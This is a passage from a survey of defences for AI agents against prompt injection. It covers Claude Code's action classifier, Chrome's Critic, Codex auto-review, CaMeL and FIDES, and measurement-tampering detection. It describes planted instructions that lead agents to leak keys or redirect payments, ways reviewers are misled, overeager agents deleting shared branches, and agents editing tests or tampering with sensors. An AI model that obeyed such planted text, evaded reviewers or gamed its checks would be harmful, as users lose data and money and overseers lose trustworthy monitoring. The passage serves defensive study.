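The classifier can refuse the command without any information about the file, because getting a project running does not require sending passwords to an outside address. It would have the same grounds for refusing if the file had not prompted the upload.

Claude Code also removes the agent's prose before passing the transcript to the classifier, as Zanolini hid the justification from the payment monitors. Otherwise a hijacked or overconfident agent could write that the user had implicitly approved the upload earlier, and that claim might mislead the classifier.

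An agent can't easily hide a harmful command in a script it writes, because the classifier can read the script's text in an earlier tool call and judge what the script would do. The classifier hasn't read scripts that the agent downloads, so by default it blocks commands that download and run code.

When the classifier refuses an action, Claude Code passes the refusal back to the agent and tells it to look for a safer route instead of working around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

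### A planted instruction in Chrome

Chrome's agent clicks, types and moves between web pages for the user. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) explains that one model, the planner, reads the pages and proposes each action. The Critic then compares the action with the user's goal and approves or rejects it. The Critic receives only metadata describing the proposed action, and no unfiltered web content. Parker does not list what the metadata includes. The design draws partly on Google DeepMind's CaMeL.

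To adapt Anthropic's example, suppose the user asks the agent to buy a T-shirt, and a customer review on the shop's page contains an instruction to copy the access keys from the user's developer account and post them to a web address. The planner reads the review and may obey it. The Critic has only the user's goal and a description of the next step, such as opening the developer site. That step has nothing to do with buying a T-shirt, so the Critic can reject it without reading the review.

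Chrome also limits which sites the agent can reach. An origin is, roughly, the part of a web address that identifies the site. For each task, Chrome is designed to keep two lists of origins relevant to the user's goal, one for origins the agent may only read and one for origins where it may also click and type. The component that approves additions to the lists does not read untrusted web content either. In the T-shirt example, both the developer site and the attacker's address would need approval. Chrome can also hide unrelated parts of a page from the agent, such as an advertisement from another site.

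These barriers are not fully independent, because a variant of the Critic decides whether a new site is relevant. If the Critic wrongly accepts that a developer account is relevant to the task, its variant might make the same mistake. Another barrier is a fixed rule that allows web addresses written by the model only if they are known and public. A web address can carry stolen data to the site that receives it, and this rule blocks many such addresses without relying on a model's judgement.

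The first version of the site limits kept only one part of the full design, the list of sites where the agent may both read and act, because Google wanted to learn how often the limits would get in users' way. Even the full design would not stop an attack that stays on one relevant site. For example, a planted review on a shop's site could lead the agent to publish the user's home address in a review of its own. The shop would already be on the list, so the Critic would have to detect that the address did not belong in the review.

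### What Anthropic measured

The original classifier works in two stages. The first is fast, outputs yes or no, and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons before deciding. Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
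| 52 real overeager actions | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can release a safe action that the first one flagged, but it can't catch a dangerous action that the first one let through. It therefore reduces wrong refusals but increases unsafe approvals. Even with a wrong refusal rate of 0.4%, a session with 100 safe actions to check has about a one-in-three chance of at least one wrong refusal. This is a good reason to let the agent continue after a refusal instead of ending the session.

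An overeager agent tries to help but does more than the user allowed. In one case from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the code), and it tried to delete branches from the shared server. The 17% figure amounts to about nine missed actions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. In one case, a user asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history. The agent and the classifier had both read the same vague request. Hiding tool outputs from the classifier can't prevent this kind of error, because the classifier must still read the user's request.

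None of the three sets measures how often the agent and the classifier fail together under prompt injection. The real actions were harmless, the agent took the overeager ones on its own initiative, and the synthetic leaks tested whether the classifier recognized a leak, not whether a planted instruction could produce one that got past it. To measure joint failure, a tester has to plant an instruction, see whether the agent follows it, and record whether the resulting action also gets past the classifier. Multiplying the separate failure rates would not give the joint rate, because an attacker can look for an instruction that both hijacks the agent and leads to an action that looks harmless.

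Anthropic also varied what the classifier could read. Adding the agent's messages and the tool outputs made it worse at catching overeager actions. Anthropic suspects that the extra text makes the transcript harder to follow and lets the agent's view of events influence the verdict. The version that read only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions users had plainly asked for. Anthropic therefore chose to have the classifier read the user's messages and the tool calls. It published no figures for this comparison. Because the result concerns overeager agents, it is only indirect evidence about attacks.

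### Tests with attackers

In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research, a British AI safety organization, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and Apollo then tested it on a second set of attacks that Anthropic had no access to. The stronger classifier caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so these rates do not apply to everyday use.

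Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to plant instructions in material that agents would read and to record whether the whole attack succeeded. The company ran each of the 72 scenarios 10 times on each model. It also tested Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has its own automated reviewer.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without an automated reviewer | Attacks that succeeded with one |
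|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

These figures do measure joint failure. The Claude result is good evidence that the models resisted this set of attacks, but it shows little about the classifier, which had hardly anything to catch because the models almost never carried out the attacks. If the 0.09% is an average over the three models listed, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts.

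The Codex result is more informative about what a reviewer can add. With a reviewer, successful attacks fell from about 137 to 42 in 720 attempts, so roughly three in ten of the attacks that would have worked without a reviewer still worked with one. This share is approximate because the two figures come from separate runs. The attacks had been optimized against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, so neither developer's agents faced attacks built for them. OpenAI had also released a newer reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

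The programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that auto mode is better than asking people to approve action after action, but he wanted more independent confirmation of the injection results. He also doubted that any version of auto mode could stop a harmful step that looked like routine project setup. In August 2026, outside testers reported successful attacks that were not in the commissioned test set.

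### What a blind check cannot judge

Suppose a user asks the agent to cancel a job on a shared cluster, and the agent tries to cancel "job abc123". That ID may have come from a query that listed the user's jobs, or the agent may have made it up. The classifier has not read the query's result, so it cannot distinguish these cases. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for resistance to injections.

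The classifier handles the uncertainty cautiously, by treating whatever the agent chose for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. In a real case, an agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Anthropic says auto mode would block this action, since the job might have belonged to someone else. The same caution can block the deletion even when the agent has found the right job, and the user then has to name the job.

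Sometimes the agent can put the missing fact into the action itself. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a command that deletes a whole folder but uses a variable to stand for the folder's location. If the classifier hasn't seen the variable's value, it blocks the command. The agent can then repeat the command with the actual location written out, and the classifier can judge what the command would delete.

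That remedy fails when the right decision depends on whether the hidden content is true. If the user asks an agent to pay a supplier's latest invoice, the agent copies the account number from the invoice into the payment. If the invoice is forged, hiding it protects the classifier from any instructions in it, but the payment still contains the false account number, and the classifier has nothing to check it against.

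An independent source, such as the vendor record, would help here too, and Anthropic has added evidence of this kind for some coding tasks. Before a command that would discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself now runs a standard query for such work and passes the result to the classifier. Anthropic also had the classifier check whether the destination of uploaded code is public, private or trusted, because the same upload can be routine in one place and a leak in another. Anthropic strengthened the classifier after Apollo's attacks mainly through these additions, which give it facts obtained by ordinary software without letting it read everything the agent has read.

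Some gaps remain. For example, an agent may correctly look up whether a code repository is public, but Anthropic notes that the answer alone does not reach a classifier called by Claude Code itself. The user may have to state in a message whether the repository is public.

### What still reaches the check

The check has to read the proposed action, and the agent wrote that action after reading the untrusted text. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* tell developers to assume that an attacker who controls any input to a model controls all of its output. By that standard, the command in the .env example is untrusted too, even though the check never reads the file that led to it.

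Claude Code reduces this exposure by removing the agent's descriptions of its tool calls, leaving only what the computer will execute. But a command can still contain text that might sway a model. A button click gives an attacker less room for such text than a shell script does, though a message typed into a web form gives more room than a click. The Critic's resistance to such text therefore depends partly on how much of the typed message its metadata includes.

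Project instructions are another shared input. Many software projects have a file called CLAUDE.md that tells the agent how to work, and according to Anthropic, the classifier reads the same content. This is useful when the file forbids something, because one line restrains both, but a false or malicious line could mislead them too. To guard against a similar danger, Anthropic has the classifier ignore its own configuration settings if they are stored inside the project. Otherwise, a downloaded project could include rules that approve the agent's actions.

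Companies can expose the classifier to untrusted text again. Anthropic lets them attach a program that annotates the result of a tool call, and the classifier treats the annotation as information from the application. A program that reports a fixed fact, such as whether a test passed, carries little risk. One that copies text from a web page passes that untrusted text to the classifier under a more trustworthy label.

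An agent can also delegate part of its work to a second agent, called a subagent. In the subagent's session, the main agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages. A hijacked main agent could therefore instruct the subagent to upload .env, and a classifier that read only the subagent's session would treat that instruction as the user's. To prevent this, the classifier reviews the task before the subagent starts, while it can still compare it with what the user wrote.

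It reviews the subagent's work again at the end, because something the subagent read may have hijacked it. If this review finds a problem, Claude Code still delivers the subagent's report to the main agent, with a warning at the top. The main agent then has to treat the report with suspicion, but any action it takes based on the report still goes through the usual review.

The user can also pass an attacker's claim to the classifier. If the agent asks to send the settings file to a validation service and the user agrees, the classifier reads and trusts the user's reply. Anthropic reduces this risk by requiring an approval to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "you can force-push" does not let the agent overwrite a shared branch, because the user has not named the branch. Some blocks, such as the built-in one on leaking data, stay in place whatever the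 user writes.

### Scanners and human confirmations

Both products also have a scanner that reads the untrusted text. Claude Code's scanner examines tool outputs before the agent receives them and adds a warning if something resembles a hijacking attempt. In the .env example, the warning might be to distrust the file and return to the user's request. Chrome's scanner checks every page the agent views and, according to Parker, blocks actions based on content it classifies as a deliberate attack.

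A scanner reads the same text as the agent, so one cleverly worded page could get past the scanner and hijack the agent, but the blind check would not have read that page. Anthropic argues that getting past both the scanner and the blind check is much harder than getting past either one. That is plausible for planted instructions, but a forged record contains no instructions for the scanner to detect.

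Chrome asks the user to confirm before the agent visits a sensitive site on a fixed list, such as one for banking or medical records. The agent also needs permission to sign in with a saved password, which the model can't see. Before a purchase, payment or message, the agent tries to pause and either ask for permission or hand the step to the user. A log in the browser tab shows what the agent has done so far.

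These confirmations are most useful when they show the user something the agent did not write, such as the shop's own payment page with the price and delivery address. They can't reveal that the page itself is false, and they would lose their value if they came too often. Brave, which makes a competing browser, decided against asking for permission on each new site because, in its experience, frequent prompts with little context teach people to ignore warnings. It asks only when its automated check flags an action as suspicious.

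Claude Code users can require a prompt for particular commands, such as uploading code, and leave the rest to the classifier. Anthropic warns that the simplest of these rules, which match the beginning of a command, can miss an upload if the agent writes the command in a different form. Some customers check riskier work themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who verifies each tool call when an agent is working on live infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, uses auto mode for all his coding but reviews comments on colleagues' code before the agent sends them.

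### The two designs in late 2026, and the alternative

By November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Sessions start in manual mode by default if they run without a user present or belong to an organization with special settings for American health-privacy law. The default classifier is now Claude Sonnet 5; the first version used Sonnet 4.6.

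The check still reads the user's messages, the project instructions, the facts that Claude Code adds, and the agent's tool calls, except for simple lookups such as file reads. This is how Anthropic describes review requests that Claude Code itself sends. In a growing number of sessions, Anthropic's servers review the actions instead, as part of the agent's own model requests.

Chrome has kept its basic design. Berschadski (2026) writes in *Future Mode Part 2* that, as of August, the Critic still read only an action's metadata, and Chrome still limited the agent to relevant sites and required human approval for high-stakes steps. He writes that the Critic vetoes a hijacked agent's action "instantly", but neither he nor Parker gives an error rate, so outsiders can't compare the Critic's accuracy with that of Anthropic's classifier.

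Brave uses much the same arrangement in its AI browsing feature, which was still an optional test in May 2026. A second model receives the user's request and the agent's response but no raw web pages. Brave concedes that a malicious page could still attack the second model by influencing the agent's response. To limit the damage, Brave runs the agent in a separate browser profile that isn't logged in to the user's usual accounts.

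OpenAI made the opposite choice for Codex. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the Codex reviewer reads the user's messages, the agent's visible messages and the relevant tool outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also run its own read-only checks but seldom does. Such a reviewer could confirm that "job abc123" came from a genuine query, or recognize that an upload follows a planted instruction instead of the user's request. But the planted text can also mislead the reviewer.

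Codex relies first on a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits which files and networks the agent can use. The reviewer considers only actions that would go outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, of which 720 needed review. The reviewer refused seven, and only three ended with a question to the user.

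On synthetic tests, the reviewer stopped 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of injected attacks that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. Trębacz and colleagues also found cases in which testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they do not expect this kind of system to provide guarantees. The test cases differ from Anthropic's, so the two sets of figures are not comparable. The Trajectory Labs results don't show which design is better either, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack before any reviewer was involved. A fair comparison would put the same agent under the same attacks and change only what its reviewer can read.

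## Limiting what untrusted data can do: CaMeL and FIDES

The reviewers in Claude Code, Chrome and Codex are language models, so the wording of what they read can still sway them. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, and FIDES, from Microsoft, use an ordinary program to decide on each tool call. The program tracks where each piece of data came from and applies a written policy on how the agent may use data from that source. Because the program doesn't interpret documents, it isn't swayed by instructions planted in them, but it also can't distinguish a genuine account number from a forged one.

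### One request through CaMeL

CaMeL builds on the dual-LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model plans the task and can call tools, but never reads untrusted data. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads that data and stores its answers in named variables. The privileged model can pass these variables along without reading their contents.

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues found a gap in this pattern and designed CaMeL to close it. Willison explains their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name.

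1. The privileged model reads the request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python: find the notes, extract the document's name, extract Bob's address, fetch the document, send it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the notes and tags them as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns a name and an address. The interpreter tags both as coming from the notes.
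4. The interpreter fetches the document and tags it with the people who may read it.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies the policy for e-mail. The policy might allow only addresses that the user already trusts, or only recipients who may read the document. If the address fails, CaMeL can ask the user.

Suppose someone has added a line to the notes telling AI assistants to send the document to an outside address and then delete the user's files. The deletion can't happen, because the program was complete before any model read the notes and has no step that deletes files. But the quarantined model may well return the outside address as Bob's. The dual-LLM pattern alone would send the document there, whereas CaMeL's policy blocks the message or refers it to the user.

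The planted line could still make the quarantined model return the name of the wrong document, or the address of the wrong colleague on the trusted list. The resulting e-mail would have the same tags as the one the user wanted, so the interpreter would send it.

### Labels in FIDES

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe, puts two labels on each piece of data. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If the agent derives *z* from *x* and *y*, then

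label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

where ⊔ takes the more restrictive value of each label. Anything derived from trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Carla may read one document and Bob, Carla and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carla may read a summary of both.

FIDES cannot determine exactly which parts of a conversation influenced a language model's output, so it gives the output the combined label of everything in the conversation. A single untrusted e-mail would therefore make every later action untrusted. To avoid this, FIDES hides a tool's result in a variable whenever showing it to the planning model would make the conversation's label more restrictive. The planner can still pass the variable to a tool or have a quarantined model answer questions about its contents.

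CaMeL's planner must write the whole program in advance, while FIDES's planner chooses one step at a time and may open a variable if it needs to know the contents. Opening a variable makes the conversation untrusted, and a strict policy then blocks any consequential action, such as a payment. FIDES can therefore attempt some tasks in which the next step depends on a document's contents, but it may have to stop before the last step.

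As a compromise, a policy may let the planner act on a yes or no it requested from the quarantined model, because an attacker can't fit an instruction into one bit. But in one of Costa and colleagues' examples, a user wants to book a hotel if its rating is above 4, and a false rating can change the answer from no to yes without any instruction.

### Tasks completed and attacks stopped

Both groups tested their designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office, travel service, bank and Slack workspace. Its attacks are instructions planted in the data that the agent reads. Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence.

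Costa and colleagues ran FIDES with two OpenAI models. These are the results without attacks for the stronger one, o1:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 70% | 82% | 96% | 88% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 48% | 75% | 38% | 17% |
| FIDES, policies off | 78% | 75% | 79% | 79% |
| FIDES, policies on | 65% | 68% | 56% | 54% |

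Averaged over the four settings, the undefended agent completed 84% of tasks, the ordinary agent with policies completed 44%, and FIDES with its policies completed 61%. Hiding data in variables therefore recovered a good part of the tasks lost to the policies.

With the other model, GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against the undefended agent. With FIDES, 21 succeeded when its policies were off and none when they were on. These counts exclude attacks that AgentDojo scored as successful but Costa and colleagues did not, such as one that only made the agent recommend a particular place to visit.

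The attack was standard and was not written to defeat FIDES. This matters less than it would if a language model were the check, because rewording an attack does not change the data's label. The way the labels were assigned is a bigger concern. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks targeted it, so they knew in advance where the attacks would come from, whereas a company using FIDES would have to work that out itself.

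FIDES also needs extra model calls, which take time and tokens. Costa and colleagues had not optimized for this and give no figure.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two newer models. CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks with one model and 71% with the other when its policies were off, but only 37.5% with either model when they were on. The policies stopped all 588 attacks in the runs that finished, but only 5 of 622 attacks had succeeded without them.

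The policies added so little protection partly because writing the plan first already defeats many of the benchmark's attacks. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, the attack needs a tool call or file access that a plan for the task would never include. The one exception was a task to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's planner wrote a program with an instruction for each tool, so the file's contents determined which ones ran, and an attack succeeded.

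Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object to how researchers usually compare these systems with undefended agents. They point out that real agents already ask a person for approval before most consequential actions, so a fair comparison would count those requests as well as completed tasks. Even basic label tracking cut the requests on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.5, with no drop in completed tasks. Their agent Prudentia, which knows the policies and plans around them, cut the requests by a factor of up to 1.9.

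### Holes in the tracking

An interpreter that doesn't follow instructions in untrusted data can still have bugs. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter treated untrusted text as trusted after a program inserted it into a longer string. They also found a subtler leak. Suppose a program sets a public variable to "rich" and changes it to "poor" only if a secret bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the change never runs, so the variable keeps its public label even though it reveals that the balance is high. FIDES has a related gap by design because it does not track what an observer could infer from the sequence of tool calls.

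Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents and gave machine-checked proofs that its interpreter tracks labels soundly. Their agent, Randori, completed 65% to 75% of the banking tasks with its checks on and resisted 1,294 of 1,296 attacks. The two failures, discussed below, were not caused by bugs.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents give each other work. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) set up three agents, each protected by its own copy of CaMeL, and asked them to send Julie a Slack message summarizing job applicants. The database contained a planted instruction to e-mail the data to an outsider. The first two agents kept to their plans, but the coordinating agent pasted the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the third agent. The third agent treated the request as coming from its user and added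 the e-mail to its plan.

Their remedy splits each request between agents in two. One part holds instructions and may not depend on any tool output, and the other holds data that the receiving planner can't see. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent and never with the split requests. (They set no policies, so this measures only how well CaMeL protects the plan.)

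On a second benchmark, in which agents share professional tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL still lowered task completion by about 22 percentage points on average, and by 13 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Splitting the requests lowered it by another 3 points on average, but by less than 1 for those two, so better planners seem to lose less when they have to plan without seeing the untrusted data.

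Even a fixed plan can contain a dangerous choice. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen.

Some computer-use agents have a planner that writes out many contingencies in advance. An attacker who draws a fake button on a web page can steer such an agent into a harmful branch that the plan allows. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) offers a defence, but leaves open how to check the meaning of free-form content.

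Other work tries to make the tracking more exact or the rules more expressive. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which presents a rival method, tested FIDES on 400 scenarios of its own. FIDES raised 106 false alarms and missed 92 real cases of influence. In many of the missed cases, an agent had reworded data or reused it in a later session. *Sightline* (2026) removes labels from inputs that did not affect a tool call. In a replay of an agent under attack, a FIDES-style policy using the remaining labels still stopped all 34 attack calls. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds rules to CaMeL that cover a whole run, such as requiring that a certain step eventually happen.

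### FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its software for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. An attacker plants an instruction in a report for the agent to read the .env file and post its contents as a public comment. The agent may be fooled into reading the file, but the framework blocks the comment because the file is labelled private and the comment tool accepts only public data.

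The developer has to label each source of data, and the framework treats data from any unlabeled source as trusted and public. Microsoft lists this default among the current limitations and is considering a stricter one. The labels are themselves a shared input, because one wrong label misleads every policy that relies on it.

### The forged account number

In the earlier example, a user asks an agent to pay a supplier's latest invoice. The user's decision to pay is trusted, but the account number is not, because it comes from the invoice. The policy determines what happens next.

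| Policy for payments | Genuine invoice | Invoice with a forged account number |
|---|---|---|
| Every value in the payment must be trusted | Refused | Refused |
| Only the decision to pay must be trusted | Paid | Paid to the thief |
| The account must also be on an approved list | Paid, if the supplier's account is listed | Refused |

Costa and colleagues describe the first policy in the body of their paper and use the second for sending money in their AgentDojo tests. Under the second policy, a thief can redirect a payment either by forging the account number or by planting an instruction that gets the quarantined model to return a different one. The planted instruction can't add a second payment to the plan.

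The third policy separates the two invoices, but only because the approved list is a trusted anchor. CaMeL or FIDES could reliably enforce that policy, but the list would have to come from elsewhere. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* also distinguishes whether data may flow into an action from whether the data is correct. That difference is why its CaMeL-style gate made no payments.

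Randori's two failures illustrate this choice. The user had asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the contents with a different payment request. Randori's planner can endorse untrusted data, which means declaring it trusted for a particular use, and it had endorsed the file. When Garby and colleagues removed that ability, the agent blocked the attack but could no longer do the task when the file was genuine.

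CaMeL failed on the same case in its own evaluation, and its designers say it isn't meant to stop such attacks. Garby and colleagues call such cases the "semantic limit of information-flow defences". That seems right, and it is not a serious criticism of a system built to stop hijacking. The limit becomes a problem if a company takes "provably secure" to mean that the payments are correct.

More precise labels would not remove the limit. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) considers an attacker who lawfully publishes an entry in a catalogue. The entry is accurately labelled as coming from the catalogue, so a policy that accepts catalogue entries accepts it. Costa and colleagues suggest that a system might upgrade a document to trusted after a classifier finds no injection in it, though they warn against relying too much on such classifiers. A forged invoice that contains no instruction would pass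 this check.

### What the user's approval rests on

The designers mainly handle blocked actions by asking the user. CaMeL can ask before it sends mail to an unknown address, and Microsoft's version can turn a blocked call into a request for approval. This works when the user knows something that the agent doesn't. Someone who writes to Bob every week will probably notice an unfamiliar address. But few people know a supplier's account number by heart, and a user who checks it against the forged invoice it came from will find that it matches.

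The approval request does little to help the user tell a fraudulent invoice from an honest one. Microsoft's prompt names the tool and the label that caused the block, which tells the user that the number came from an untrusted document, but this is also true of every honest invoice. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that frequent requests can wear users down, and under the strict policy every payment based on an invoice would trigger one.

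Prudentia reduces the number of requests by letting the user endorse data instead of approving each action. If an e-mail lists ten jobs, the user can endorse it once and the agent does all ten without asking again. One careless endorsement therefore lets ten bad actions through instead of one. Kolluri and colleagues counted requests only in runs without attacks and assumed the user would approve them, so their results measure the user's workload but not how many forgeries a user would catch.

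A better plan might include the cross-check against the vendor record and ask the user only if the account numbers differ. Text planted in the invoice could not remove the cross-check, because the plan would be fixed before any model read the invoice.

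## When every sensor may be wrong: detecting tampered measurements

Like most of the remedies so far, checking a payment against the vendor record needs at least one source that the error has not reached. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask what an overseer can do when every reading may be false. Writing for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organization, they suggest looking for the missing evidence inside the AI model.

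### The diamond and the camera

In their example, an AI system operates a vault's equipment to protect a diamond from thieves. People can't follow the system's more complicated plans, but they can watch the room through a camera. The system includes a predictor, a model that takes the footage so far and a possible plan, and outputs what the camera would show if the system carried out the plan. People judge some of these predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system searches for plans that the second model rates highly.

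A plan that stops the thieves produces a good video, but so does a plan that lets them take the diamond and feeds a false image to the camera. The camera is a shared input because the system chooses plans by what the camera will show, people judge the plans by the same video, and their judgements then become the training signal. The agent's actions can therefore corrupt the evidence people use to check it. The search may pick the tampering plan simply because it scores well, without any intent to deceive.

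Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install many independent sensors, but they don't want to rely on them because a sufficiently capable system might find a plan that fools every sensor. They consider it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from its own security system. If a plan alters every reading consistently, comparing the readings won't reveal the tampering, as with the false meter readings on the power grid.

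They argue that to predict that the camera will still show a diamond after a thief has taken it, the predictor has to account for the tampering somewhere in its computation. The model therefore contains, in some form, information that the video lacks. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a model to report such information. If an overseer could ask whether the diamond was still there and get a reliable answer, it would not matter that the camera was wrong.

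### Two reporters with the same training score

The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a part of the model that answers questions using the predictor's internal computation. People train it on simple scenes where they are sure what happened, and hope it will also answer honestly about scenes they cannot follow.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the plan and the video, and gives that as its answer. As long as people judge the scenes correctly, both reporters give the same answers and get the same scores. But if a hacked camera shows a diamond that is gone, the direct translator reports that it is missing, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

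If people label a few tampered scenes as safe, the simulator reproduces their mistakes and scores better than the translator, whose correct answers are marked wrong. The false camera picture therefore affects the reporter through the labels, even if the reporter never uses the camera.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this argument, in which the evaluator may be a person or a program. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, every model that performs optimally will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce an honest model or one that simulates the evaluator, and feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee which.

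The theorem shows that training can't be guaranteed to succeed, but it may still work in practice, and the theorem does not estimate how often it would go wrong. The theorem also does not rule out methods that examine a model's internal states as well as its answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, telling it the quality each time, and then asking it in use for answers suited to an ideal evaluator. This still relies on evaluators' feedback, so it probably can't guarantee success either.

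### The 2023 benchmarks

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) turned the vault into an experimental dataset and added three others. Each case has a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer that the detection methods never receive in training.

Each text in the vault dataset is a short computer program. A list called the vault starts with a diamond in it, then one piece of code acts as protector and another as robber. Three measurements then check whether something in the vault is as shiny as a diamond, whether something is as hard as one, and whether the vault's printed description mentions one. In one example, the robber removes the diamond, but a rock of the same hardness remains, and the protector has rewritten the code that reports the shine and the description. All three measurements are therefore positive even though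 the diamond is gone.

| Dataset | Measurements | Hidden fact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Shine, hardness and printed description | Whether the diamond is there | Several methods clearly beat the simplest ones |
| Generated stories | Three checks by an auditor | Whether an AI in the story made its target profit | The best method helped but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | Three features of a rewritten text | Whether the original text met a condition | The best method helped somewhat |
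| Function correctness | Results of software tests | Whether a program is correct | Nothing beat the simplest methods |

In the vault dataset, 5,000 training programs are known to be clean because they use only simple actions that cannot produce a false positive measurement. Another 20,000 may involve tampering, and in a tenth of those, all three measurements are positive although the diamond is gone. Roger and colleagues compare the clean programs to an early stage of training, when an AI still imitates people and they understand what it is doing. Every method depends on the clean programs being free of tampering, and these programs include no examples of successful deception.

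The simplest methods train a model to predict the measurements, either on clean cases alone or on all cases. The method that did best on most datasets works as follows:

1. Train a model to predict every measurement from the text.
2. Collect the cases in which the measurements disagree. In the vault dataset, this is strong evidence that somebody tampered with at least one.
3. Train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to distinguish these cases from the clean ones.
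4. Apply the probe to cases in which all the measurements are positive, and treat those that resemble the inconsistent cases as suspect.

The first method uses clumsy tampering, which is easy to detect because the measurements disagree, to find skilful tampering that leaves them in agreement. The second trains a probe to distinguish clean positive cases from unverified positive ones. It assumes that the fakes among the unverified cases look less like the clean cases than the genuine ones do. The third, exclusion fine-tuning, retrains the model's overall verdict without the unverified cases in which every measurement is positive, in the hope that the verdict will depend on whether the diamond is actually there and not on tampered measurements.

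Roger and colleagues rate each method by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen genuine case higher than a randomly chosen fake. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. On the vault dataset, the AUROC was 0.93 for the first probe, 0.91 for the second and 0.89 for exclusion fine-tuning.

Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.93 would reject many genuine cases if an operator wanted to catch nearly every fake. If genuine and fake cases both have normally distributed scores with the same spread, a detector that misses only 5% of the fakes would reject about a third of the genuine cases.

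The accompanying post, *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, concludes that on most of the datasets the best method does not come close to a probe trained with the true answers. On the function correctness dataset, part of the difficulty was that the model could not predict the test results well, so its internal states may have held little useful information. All these cases came from fixed datasets, and no agent had learned to avoid the detector. Such an agent would presumably have made detection harder.

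### The agent's tampering and the outsider's

Coding agents can already tamper with measurements, because developers often judge an agent's program by running tests that the agent can edit. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts any change to the test files as reward hacking (getting a good score by illegitimate means). A change counts whatever the agent intended, and even if the finished program is correct.

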